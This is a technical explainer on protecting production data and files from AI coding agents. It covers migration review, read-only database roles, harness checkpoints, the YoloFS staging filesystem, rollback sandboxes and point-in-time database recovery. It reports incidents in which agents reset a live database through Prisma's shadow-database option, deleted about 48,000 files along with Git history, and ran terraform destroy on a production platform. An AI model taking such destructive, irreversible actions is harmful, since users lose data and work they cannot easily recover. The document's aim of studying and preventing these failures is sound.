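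4. The developer approves the migration, and Replit runs it on production.

The agent has no production credential at any point, but its change can still destroy production data. The comparison in step 2 sees only that `voucher` has gone and `voucher_code` has appeared. Two different migrations would produce that result:

```sql
-- Keeps the voucher on every past order
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN voucher TO voucher_code;

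-- Deletes the voucher from every past order
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN voucher;
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN voucher_code text;
```

Replit asks the developer whether the change is a rename. If the developer doesn't confirm that it is, the data disappears. The developer may not know, because the agent made the decision, perhaps hours earlier. The preview might not help, because new orders would work with an empty column. The developer would have to open an old order to notice the loss.

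In a third forum thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user with decades of database experience wanted to convert a text column to a fixed list of permitted values. They would normally write a script to convert the existing data at the same time, but they couldn't see how to do this on Replit and expected publishing to break their data. Replit now lists column type changes among those that need care, because existing values may not convert.

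Other database services have similar checks. PlanetScale lets a team review a schema change before deploying it, though approval is optional. It also warns about dropped columns and tables, but the warnings only help if somebody reads them. Coutermarsh says in *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes* that a rename inspired this feature.

Deleting a database column in stages is slower but relies less on attention. Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy* describes how teams first remove every use of the column from the code, then rename it to mark it as obsolete, wait for hours or weeks, and then delete it. If something turns out to need the column during the wait, they can rename it back.

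Software can also block a dangerous migration before anyone has to review it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma 8, the newest version of a database tool for JavaScript programs, labels every step of a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive. A company could set its release system to stop whenever a step is labeled destructive. For a team whose agents write migrations, that looks like the most useful of these checks, because it works even if the reviewer is tired.

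An agent can also affect the production database through the code it writes, because the published app runs that code and needs permission to change its own database. In the same forum thread, one user starts the published app with a script that runs their own migrations. If an agent added a database reset to a script like that, the reset would run with production rights at the next release. Startup scripts therefore need as much review as migrations.

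### Reading production without changing it

An agent looking for a fault may need to read live data but rarely needs to change it. Two common ways to let it read the data without changing it are a database role without write permission and a replica.

A role is an account inside the database with its own permissions. In PostgreSQL, the web shop's developer could create one like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
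GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO agent_reader;
```

`SELECT` is the permission to read. The role has no permission to change either table and doesn't own them, so the database rejects `DROP TABLE orders`. PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes a role's sessions read-only by default, but it's a poor substitute because the role can switch it off.

A replica is a copy of the database that continuously receives changes from the original. Users who log in to it can't change the data. But replicas often copy the original's accounts and passwords too, so an agent that gets an administrator's password for the replica may be able to use it on the live database. Giving the agent a read-only role on a replica avoids this and is the safest combination.

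| The agent tries to | Read-only role on the live database | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or edit orders | Fails | Fails |
| Read customers' addresses | Succeeds if the role covers them | Succeeds if the role covers them |
| Run a very heavy query | May slow down the live shop | Mostly slows down the replica |
| Call a function that cancels an order | May succeed | Fails |
| Call a function that sends a web request | May succeed | May succeed |
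| Find an order placed a moment ago | Succeeds | May find nothing yet |

The functions in the table are small programs stored inside the database. They normally run with the permissions of whoever calls them, so `SELECT cancel_order(1042)` would fail for `agent_reader`. But a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's permissions, and PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function unless someone removes that right. A replica blocks any function that writes to the database, but it may not block one that contacts another service, for example to email a customer.

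Neither method protects personal data. Replit suggests that users check which database an app uses by asking the agent to show the five newest rows of the main table. For the web shop, that could send the names and addresses of the last five customers to the company that runs the model. PostgreSQL can limit a role to particular columns, so the developer could let the agent read only order totals and voucher codes.

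Heavy queries are easier to deal with. Madden describes limits in Prisma 8 on how many rows a query may return and how long it may run. These apply only to queries that go through Prisma, so an agent with the database password could bypass them by connecting directly. Giving the agent a replica to query keeps most of the load off the database that serves customers, whichever program the agent uses.

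### The live database that Claude Opus 5 reset

A year after Lemkin's loss, another agent destroyed live data because someone had given it a production address with full rights. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the first-hand account, a Reddit post by a pseudonymous developer, and connects it to an incident on 28 July 2026. The developer wrote that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the entire database within ten minutes, and that older models had never done so on the same project.

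According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), which is based on that post, the developer was reworking a personal website that compares software tools. They connected the agent directly to the live database at Supabase, a hosting service, and let it run commands and fix schema problems on its own.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares schemas. To work out what a project's old migrations produce, Prisma replays them in a shadow database, a second database that exists only for this purpose. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database:

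```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "<live database>"
```

Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because that database isn't supposed to contain anything of value. In this case, it then began to rebuild the tables from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer was able to recover or rebuild most of the content from backups and other sources.

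It's unclear whether the agent thought the live database was disposable or misunderstood what the option does. No one has independently confirmed the report, but the mechanism is well documented. Prisma's *About the shadow database* says that `migrate diff` needs a shadow database, and Madden quotes a warning in Prisma's documentation against using the main database's address for it. At least three people have reported the same mistake on Railway's support forum. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi) and *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim) both describe running the command with the production address, and *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) dates another case to 22 May 2026. None of the three posters blames an agent, so people seem to make this mistake too.

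Prisma already detected popular coding agents and asked for explicit confirmation before running `prisma migrate reset`, according to its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*. Prisma (2026) extended the check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss` on 17 July, eleven days before the incident. Both commands are openly destructive, but the one that wiped this database has a name that suggests a harmless comparison, so a person reading an approval prompt could easily have allowed it.

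Madden, who writes for Prisma, argues that such losses are failures of the tools rather than the agents. Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database, so this mistake is no longer possible. Each database also has a marker recording its schema version, and a migration will not run if the version does not match.

Removing dangerous commands is better than warning about them, but Madden overstates the marker's protection when he says it stops a migration with the wrong connection string. The development and production databases often have the same version before a release, so a migration meant for one would presumably run on the other. Madden accepts that no tool can stop a program that holds the production keys from connecting directly and running any command.

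Either separation or read-only access would have prevented the loss. The agent couldn't have passed the live address to Prisma if it didn't have it, and a read-only role would have caused an error when Prisma tried to delete the first table.

### Faults that appear only in production

Developers have a good reason to resist strict separation, since some faults never show up in development. Test databases are small and tidy, while production has years of odd records, many simultaneous users and connections to outside services. Suppose the voucher test passes but some customers still pay full price because a few hundred old voucher codes end with a stray space. The development database has no such codes, so the fault can't be reproduced there.

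One answer is to give the agent a masked copy of the production database, in which invented values replace the personal details. The agent can then change or delete anything without affecting a customer. The masking has to be selective, though. If it replaces the voucher codes as well as the names, it also removes the stray spaces that cause the fault. If it leaves too much in place, someone may still be able to recognise a customer. A copy also can't reproduce a problem that depends on live traffic.

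Netlify, a web hosting service, tests each proposed migration on an isolated copy of production data. This is a good way to catch a migration that fails, and it protects the original data from deletion. But if the copy is unmasked, an agent with access to it could read real customers' details.

The agent can have temporary access to the live system if the fault appears only there. SaaStr concluded after its own loss that agents should get production access only with explicit, temporary authorisation and a full record of what they do. A time limit does little to prevent an accident during the session, so temporary access should be read-only unless there is a very good reason to allow more.

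The agent can also find the fault and write the fix but leave a person to run it. Alexey Grigorev began working this way after Claude Code used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems, to wipe two websites and 2.5 years of records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he no longer lets the agent run Terraform. He reviews every plan and carries out the destructive steps himself.

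A person who runs the release can still miss a mistake, as most testers did in Anthropic's approval experiment. But releases are much rarer than approval prompts, so a team has time to test each one on a copy first and have software check it for destructive steps.

Prisma plans a service that would run migrations remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs a login that can change production. The service would take a backup just before each migration. The agent would still hold a token that can request a migration, so the protection would depend on which migrations the service rejects.

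These answers make a convincing case for letting agents read some production data, but give little reason to let agents change it. For the voucher fault, the web shop's agent could search a replica for unusual codes, reproduce the problem on a masked copy and write a correction, which the developer then runs. Waiting for the developer hardly matters for a pricing error, but it might matter a great deal during an outage at night. A team that wants its agent to act alone during an outage has to decide in advance which few operations the agent may perform, such as restarting the site or returning to the previous release.

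## Reversing changes to files

A coding agent has to change the project's files to do its work, so it can also ruin them. Keeping production separate doesn't help with a bad edit or deletion on the developer's laptop. To reverse that change, the developer needs the files as they were before the agent made it.

Four different mechanisms can supply them. A Git commit saves the project files that Git tracks. A harness checkpoint is a copy that the agent's harness makes during a session. A filesystem snapshot preserves a whole disk or folder as it stood at one moment. A staged change is one that hasn't reached the real disk yet: the original file stays where it is, and the agent's version waits in a separate store until someone accepts it. (Git's own "staging area" is something else, the list of changes that will go into the next commit.)

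| | What does it record? | When? | Could the agent delete the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Tracked files | When someone runs `git commit` | Yes, if it can write to `.git` |
| Harness checkpoint | Files edited with built-in tools, or the project's files | At each prompt or before an edit | Usually, unless a sandbox protects the folder that holds the copies |
| Filesystem snapshot | Everything on the chosen disk or folder | On a schedule or on request | Normally only with administrator rights |
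| Staged change | Every file change the agent makes | As the agent makes it | Not if the agent can't reach the underlying disk |

Suppose the web shop's agent runs without a sandbox and makes three changes while fixing the voucher test:

1. It edits `src/voucher.js`, which Git tracks.
2. It runs `rm .env`. The project's `.gitignore` file lists `.env`, so that its passwords never end up on GitHub.
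3. It runs `rm -r ~/product-photos`, which deletes a folder outside the project.

### What Git can restore

If the developer committed `voucher.js` before the session, `git restore src/voucher.js` brings the old version back. This is often enough. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31% of the cases with a known outcome were easy to reverse, for example with `git checkout`, an older command that also restores files.

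Git can't restore `.env` or the photographs because it never had a copy of either. Zhong and colleagues point out that the files people tell Git to ignore are often sensitive or large. Git also has no copy of work done since the last commit. If the developer had rewritten half of `voucher.js` by hand that morning without committing, `git restore` would discard their work along with the agent's edit. Committing before handing over a task avoids this.

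The history is also vulnerable, because Git keeps it in `.git`, an ordinary folder inside the project. Four parts of that folder matter for recovery:

- `objects` holds the contents of the saved files and commits.
- `refs` records the latest commit on each branch.
- `logs` records where the branches pointed earlier, which helps to recover a deleted branch.
- `index` lists the tracked files, with a code that identifies each file's contents but not the contents themselves.

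An agent that can write to `.git` can delete the commits needed to reverse its changes. Codex's default sandbox prevents this by making the folder read-only. With other harnesses, the developer should push the commits to a server before the session and make sure the agent has no credential that lets it delete or rewrite them there.

### A report of 48,000 deleted files

In a September 2026 Reddit post, a developer described what can happen when the only history is in the project folder. The post has since disappeared, and press reports repeat the developer's account without confirmation from Anthropic, so the details are allegations.

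According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. For the last, it had to delete and rebuild the "mirror", the folder of test copies.

The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote its own Python script for the deletion and included a check to avoid following symbolic links. The check missed the junctions because they aren't symbolic links. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 7,332 files from the old mirror and 48,218 live files.

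The script also deleted `objects`, `refs` and `logs` from the `.git` folder. The index survived, so Git could still list 7,221 files but couldn't restore any of them. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes that a local repository is not an independent backup, because one destructive command can damage both the files and their history.

Many commenters blamed the developer for not pushing the project to GitHub. Pushing it would have helped, but perhaps less than they assumed. If the figures are right, the 7,221 files in the index were only about 15% of the live files he lost. Git may never have had a copy of the rest, which might have included large data files. To recover those, he would have needed an ordinary backup on another disk or service.

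### Checkpoints in Claude Code and Gemini CLI

Harness checkpoints are automatic, so the developer doesn't have to remember to commit. Claude Code copies a file before changing it with its Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool, and each user prompt creates a checkpoint that the developer can return to. jaan.to's *Checkpointing* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's guide, adds that checkpoints remain after a session ends and that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default. The `/rewind` command restores the files, the conversation or both.

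Anthropic states that checkpoints don't track files changed by shell commands, which is their main gap. A rewind restores `voucher.js` if the agent changed it with the Edit tool, but normally not if the agent used `sed -i`, a shell command that edits files in place. Anthropic describes one exception in its documentation for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code. A rewind can reverse a shell command's change to a file that Write or Edit has also modified in the main conversation. Checkpoints don't track any edits by subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job.

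This gap matters most for deletions. Zhong and colleagues list no deletion tool among Claude Code's built-in file tools, so the agent has to delete files through the shell. A rewind therefore tends to undo edits, which the developer could often repair by hand, but not `rm`, which does the worst damage. In the web shop, it would restore neither `.env` nor the photographs. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limitation in another coding agent.

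Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, saves copies of a project's files in a shadow repository, a Git repository separate from the project's own. It does this when the user approves a built-in tool that changes files, such as `write_file`, before running the tool. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, the `/restore` command then returns all the project's files to their saved state, restores the conversation and offers the original tool call again.

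Checkpoints happen to cover some shell commands. Suppose the agent asks to edit `voucher.js` with a built-in tool, which creates a checkpoint, and then deletes `basket.js` with `rm`. Restoring the checkpoint should bring back both files, because it contains the project as it was before the edit. If the agent runs `rm` first, there may be no checkpoint to restore, since the documented trigger is a file tool rather than a shell command. Restoring also reverses any good work done after the checkpoint, including the developer's own edits.

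It's unclear whether the checkpoint restores `.env`. According to the documentation, it reverts all files in the project, but Git normally leaves out ignored files, and a shadow repository may well do the same. Developers who need `.env` restored can test this with a harmless ignored file. The product-photos folder is outside the project, so the checkpoint doesn't include it.

Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default. IBM's *Checkpointing* and Kiro's *Checkpointing* describe shadow repositories in two other command-line agents. Tabnine's agent also has a shadow repository, but the company warns that checkpointing silently saves nothing if Git isn't installed. Testing a restore in advance would reveal this problem.

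The agent can usually alter or delete the copies. openCLI's *Checkpointing*, a copy of Gemini CLI's documentation, gives the shadow repository's location as `~/.gemini/history`. An agent that mistakenly empties the developer's home directory would delete the checkpoints as well. A sandbox that limits the agent's writes to the workspace would protect them.

### Filesystem snapshots

Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, use copy-on-write, which lets them take a snapshot almost instantly without copying the files' contents. When a program later changes part of a file, the filesystem writes the new data to a free place on the disk and keeps the old data for the snapshot. The snapshot therefore takes up extra space only as files change.

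A snapshot doesn't depend on which tool made a change or whether Git tracks the file. If the developer takes one of the whole home directory before the session, it covers all three changes in the example:

| | Edit to `voucher.js` | Deletion of `.env` | Deletion of `~/product-photos` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Git commit | Reversible | Lost | Lost |
| Claude Code checkpoint | Reversible if the agent used a built-in tool | Lost, unless a built-in tool had modified it earlier | Lost |
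| Gemini CLI checkpoint | Reversible if a checkpoint came first | Uncertain | Lost |
| Snapshot of the home directory | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |

Restoring a filesystem snapshot undoes everyone's changes, not just the agent's. If the developer rolls the home directory back to 2:00, they also lose the letter they wrote at 2:30. Copying individual files out of the snapshot avoids this, but the developer has to work out which files the agent damaged. Zhong and colleagues also note that ZFS and Btrfs store data in their own formats, so a developer whose disk uses another filesystem would first have to move their files.

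OverlayFS, a filesystem built into Linux, can keep an agent's changes separate on an ordinary disk. It puts a writable layer on top of a read-only one and shows programs the two combined. New and changed files go into the upper layer, and deleting a file leaves a marker there that hides the original. Discarding the upper layer reverses the agent's changes to the files.

With only one upper layer, the developer has to keep or discard all of the agent's changes together. Reversing individual commands requires a new layer for each command, and OverlayFS slows down as the number of layers grows. In Zhong and colleagues' test, OverlayFS couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots. Renaming a large file is also slow, because OverlayFS copies the whole file into the upper layer even though its contents haven't changed.

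### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to avoid these problems. It runs on Linux on top of the existing filesystem, and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI. If the web shop's agent ran the three changes as one script, YoloFS would handle them like this:

1. The harness passes the script to YoloFS, which runs it with the YoloFS view as its entire disk. The script has no other route to the real files.
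2. The script opens `voucher.js` for writing. YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the edit changes only that copy.
3. The script deletes `.env` and the photographs. YoloFS marks those paths as absent in the agent's view and leaves the originals on the disk. A rename works in a similar way and copies nothing.
4. YoloFS records each of these changes in a journal, a list to which it only ever adds.
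5. When the script ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. It then shows the agent a summary of the files that the script created, modified or deleted.
6. If the agent notices something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse its decision to go back.
7. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the overall changes and decides whether to commit them to the real disk, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't make this decision.

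If the photo folder held one picture, the journal would look roughly like this, with shortened paths:

```
S  shop/src/voucher.js      1   shop/src/voucher.js
D  shop/.env                    shop/.env
D  product-photos/mug.jpg       product-photos/mug.jpg
D  product-photos               product-photos
P  snapshot-1
```

`S` means the path now uses a copy in the store, in this case copy number 1. `D` marks a deletion, and `P` marks a snapshot. The last item in each `S` or `D` line identifies what was at that path before, so YoloFS can work out what one command changed by reading only that command's part of the journal.

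After a snapshot, the next write to `voucher.js` creates another copy instead of changing copy 1. YoloFS keeps the current view in memory and reads the journal only for reviewing changes or going back to an earlier state, so ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In a test that repeatedly changed and built the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

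Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has access rules. By default, it prompts the user before a command accesses the home directory, and the prompt shows the exact path and operation. In the example, the developer would probably see a prompt about `product-photos` before the script could delete anything there. If they allowed the access without thinking, the deletion would still only be staged.

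Staging has a drawback for people who work alongside the agent. Until the commit, the developer's editor shows the old files, because the editor runs outside YoloFS. If the developer changes `voucher.js` in the meantime, committing the agent's version could presumably overwrite their work.

Sandlock, the research sandbox by Wang and Zheng, also has a staged workspace. It captures the file changes a command makes, then merges them, discards them or keeps them for inspection. It needs no administrator rights, and a dry-run option lets the developer preview the changes.

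### Testing YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice hidden damage if it could see what a command had changed. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code check or a clean-up, also destroyed files. In some tasks, the agent could discover this beforehand by reading a short script, but in three the destructive program was compiled, so the agent had no source code to read.

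Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran the destructive command in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it analysed the compiled program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In one of these, a tool that should only have checked the code for errors had deleted two files. Claude considered this unusual and restored the previous snapshot.

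In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them because they seemed to fit the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude considered normal. An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings, which Claude judged safe.

The changes in all 11 tasks stayed off the real disk because, by design, nothing reaches it without a commit. Nobody tested whether a person would have spotted the three bad changes during the review. A list of deleted files is much easier to judge than a raw command, but a tired developer could still approve it without reading it, as with an approval prompt.

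The test also had only 11 tasks, so a 95% confidence interval for the rate of self-correction runs from about 39% to 94%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to notice. In a real project, an installation can change thousands of files, and two missing ones could be easy to miss in the summary. Only one combination of harness and model used YoloFS, and the researchers designed both the system and the tasks. Still, the result is promising because it shows that a model can use this information without special prompting.

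A second test measured how much YoloFS gets in the way. It used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions Claude Code asked the user, without making it less successful. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where there were no questions with YoloFS and 0.8 per task with Claude Code alone. Codex did equally well on both measures, because its sandbox also allows changes inside the project without asking. But Codex makes those changes directly on the disk, whereas YoloFS still lets the user reject them.

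These tasks provide little evidence about longer jobs, in which an agent might react to a harmless change by undoing good work. Software also answered the questions, always allowing the access, so the test counted interruptions but didn't measure how well people answer the questions.

### A sandbox that rolls back failed commands

YoloFS leaves the final decision to a person. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Boyang Yan (2025) tried to automate it by treating each command like a database transaction, so that it either succeeds completely or leaves everything as it was.

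Yan's prototype sorts commands by their text. It runs read-only commands directly and blocks a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the whole workspace. If the command returns a nonzero exit code, which normally means it failed, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise it deletes the copy and keeps the changes.

A command can return a successful exit code after doing something the user didn't want. For example, `rm .env` returns zero if it deletes the file, and the prototype would then delete the copy that could have restored it. All three changes in the web shop would remain unless the block list caught one of the commands. The method is much better suited to a package installation that fails halfway and leaves the project broken.

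Yan tested ten scenarios, five ordinary and five involving errors or destructive commands, and reports 20 attempts in each of four categories. The prototype handled all 80 correctly, including 20 failed commands that it rolled back. The agent used a model with about 26 million parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial coding agents. The tests therefore show that the mechanism works on prepared cases, but not how it would handle the mistakes of a capable agent.

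The copying also takes time. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with the prototype, which had to copy a 250 MB workspace. The paper reports the overhead as 14.5%, but these times give about 39%. If the delay grows in proportion to size, a 10 GB project would add over a minute to every command that isn't read-only. Copy-on-write avoids most of this delay, and Yan suggests using ZFS snapshots in a later version.

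### Programs that keep running after a restore

Restoring files can leave a session inconsistent if programs are still running. Suppose the web shop's agent starts a local test server, which loads the edited `voucher.js` into memory. If the developer then restores the old file, the server may keep using the edited code until it restarts, so a test against it could check code that is no longer on disk.

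The opposite mismatch, where a program returns to an earlier state but the files don't, is just as bad because the program may rely on a package that the agent has since removed. The conversation can also stop matching the files. If the developer rewinds only the files in Claude Code, the prompt still contains the agent's record of the undone edits.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox that saves files and process memory together. They built it for agents that try several solutions to a problem and repeatedly return to an earlier point, and for training models on many parallel attempts. It works in four steps:

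1. The process that carries out the agent's commands finishes an action and waits for the model's next response. At this point, it isn't halfway through writing a file.
2. DeltaBox makes the current writable file layer read-only and adds an empty layer on top. This resembles OverlayFS, except that DeltaBox can change the layers while programs have files open.
3. It duplicates the waiting process and freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until one of them changes something, so this takes little time. In the background, DeltaBox also saves the process to disk as a slower fallback.
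4. To go back, it ends the current process, switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate. That process continues from the moment of the checkpoint, with the files it expects.

DeltaBox can do this quickly because little changes between one action and the next. In the sessions that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and only 0.005% of the file data. They compared DeltaBox with other methods on recorded attempts to fix bugs in real software projects:

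| | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, saving a whole microVM | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, saving a whole microVM | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating earlier commands | 313 ms, once at the start | 14,221 ms |

Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the agent waits for the model. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen duplicate to free memory, restoring from the fallback takes 9.29 milliseconds. Either method is fast enough for a harness to save a checkpoint after every action. Dong and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves on a server with 96 processor cores, but the gap is so large that slower hardware is unlikely to reverse it.

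The fastest restore also works only if the agent has no other programs running at the checkpoint. The web shop's test server would be running, so DeltaBox would have to use the fallback, and a large server could take longer to restore than the processes in the test.

DeltaBox restores only the task's repository, not other files in the microVM, so it wouldn't bring back a deleted photo folder stored outside the repository. It also can't reverse a change to a remote service, such as a database write.

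A developer who restores files by hand can avoid most inconsistencies by stopping the programs that the agent started, restoring the files, reinstalling the packages if the package list has changed, and then restarting the programs. Rewinding the conversation to the same point, or starting a new one, keeps the agent from relying on edits that no longer exist.

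## Reversing changes to databases and cloud infrastructure

The web shop's orders are stored in a cloud database, so no file checkpoint can bring them back. Suppose the agent gets the production password after all and resets the database at 16:00. How much the developer can recover depends on which copies exist, how old they are and whether the agent destroyed them too.

### Snapshots, backups, replicas and branches

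People tend to call any second copy of a database a backup, but the copies behave very differently after a deletion:

- A snapshot is a copy of the database as it stood at one moment, such as 02:00.
- A backup is a copy that someone keeps so that it survives the loss of the original. A snapshot counts as a backup only if it meets that test.
- A replica, which the agent can use to read live data, keeps copying every change from the original.
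- A branch, as *BranchBench* (2026) defines it, is a named version of a database that can change independently of its parent. The two share as much unchanged data as possible, so creating a branch needs little copying.
- Point-in-time recovery restores a database to any chosen moment within a retention period, by replaying a log of its changes.

| | The agent deletes the orders table | The agent deletes the whole database server |
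|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from 02:00 | Has the orders up to 02:00 | Survives only if the provider keeps it |
| Replica | Loses the table too, usually within seconds | May survive |
| Branch from 09:00 | Has the orders up to 09:00 | May disappear, because it shares storage with its parent |
| Point-in-time recovery | Can return to the moment before the deletion | Works only if the base copy and the log survive |

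A replica protects against a broken machine, but it also repeats any destructive command the agent runs. It can still help if the agent deletes the whole database server. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, a replica in the same region then becomes an independent database.

Branches are most useful before anything goes wrong. The agent can try a migration on a branch, and the developer can discard the branch if the result is bad. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks.

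Current systems weren't built for this. According to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), many took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and Neon needed 43 times more storage in a test with many schema changes. The tests simulate agents that explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives. The web shop's agent needs only one or two branches, so the delay and extra storage shouldn't deter the developer.

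### Recovery from a base copy and a log

PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes the method for one widely used database. For the web shop, it would work like this:

1. PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log.
2. At 02:00, a scheduled job makes a base backup, a full copy of those files.
3. During the day, PostgreSQL copies each finished piece of the log, normally 16 MB, to separate storage.
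4. At 16:00, the agent deletes the tables. The log records this as well.
5. The developer restores the base backup on a new server and has PostgreSQL replay the log up to 15:59:59.

Two settings control the last step:

```
restore_command = 'cp /mnt/archive/%f "%p"'
recovery_target_time = '2026-06-01 15:59:59'
```

The first setting specifies where PostgreSQL can find the log, and the second specifies when to stop replaying it. Without a stopping time, PostgreSQL would replay the log to the end and delete the orders again.

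The log has to be unbroken from the base backup onwards. An export made with `pg_dump`, a common backup tool, can't serve as the base backup because it lacks information the replay needs. The method also restores everything on the database server, so a developer who wants only the `orders` table has to restore the whole server elsewhere and copy the table across.

If the agent deletes the tables but the server still exists, the log is complete, and the shop loses almost nothing from before 16:00. If the agent deletes the server, only the archived part of the log remains. PostgreSQL archives each piece of the log once that piece is full, so a quiet shop could have hours of orders that aren't yet archived. Setting `archive_timeout` to a minute or so, which PostgreSQL's documentation describes as reasonable, forces it to archive more often. RDS uploads its logs every five minutes, according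 to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Now suppose the shop has no log, only the nightly copy from 02:00. After the 16:00 reset, the developer can only restore the data as it was at 02:00, which is the recovery point, so the shop loses 14 hours of orders. If the developer takes half an hour to notice the problem and an hour and a half to restore the copy, the shop reopens at 18:00, and the recovery time is two hours. Companies often limit how far back the recovery point can be and how long recovery can take. These limits are called the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

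With a copy every *T* hours and a failure at a random time, the loss is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. The expected loss is therefore

**(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *t* d*t* = *T*/2**

Restoring from a nightly copy loses 12 hours of data on average and 24 at worst. Uploading the log every five minutes reduces the loss to two and a half minutes on average and about five at worst. The developer can also take a snapshot just before starting the agent. If the session begins at 15:00, restoring that snapshot after the 16:00 reset loses one hour of orders, even without a log.

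Recovery time depends partly on how many logged changes the database must replay. RDS first restores the snapshot closest to the chosen moment and then applies the log, according to an AWS support article on slow restores. A busy database therefore takes longer to recover. A team that makes a base copy only once a month could still recover to the last second, but it might wait a long time while the database replays weeks of changes.

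The history also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the damage. Suppose a migration empties the `voucher` column for all past orders on 1 June, and nobody opens an old order until 9 June. Seven days of history reach back only to 2 June, when the column was already empty. Replit keeps seven days by default and offers between six hours and 28 days, depending on the plan. RDS keeps automated snapshots for at most 35 days, according to AWS. An occasional snapshot with no expiry date can recover data when the damage is noticed later than that. One from May would still have the voucher codes for every order placed before it was taken.

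### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev, who stopped letting Claude Code run Terraform after it wiped his systems, runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine learning engineering. Its course platform ran on Amazon's cloud and stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in an RDS database. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the platform on 26 February 2026. He gives more detail in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

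Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, which reads a description of the cloud systems that should exist and keeps a state file listing the systems it already manages. `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

1. At about 22:00, Grigorev had Claude deploy a second website. Claude advised him to create a separate Terraform project. He put the site in the existing one, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
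2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and planned about a hundred new systems instead of five or six. Claude was running without permission checks and had created some of them before Grigorev stopped it.
3. He told Claude to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive with the real state file from his old computer.
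4. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the production systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Grigorev let it run, believing that it would delete only the duplicates. At about 23:00, it deleted the database, the network, the application servers and the load balancers.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion, since the missing state file had only caused Terraform to create extra resources. Restoring the file put the production systems at risk, because `destroy` would then delete them too.

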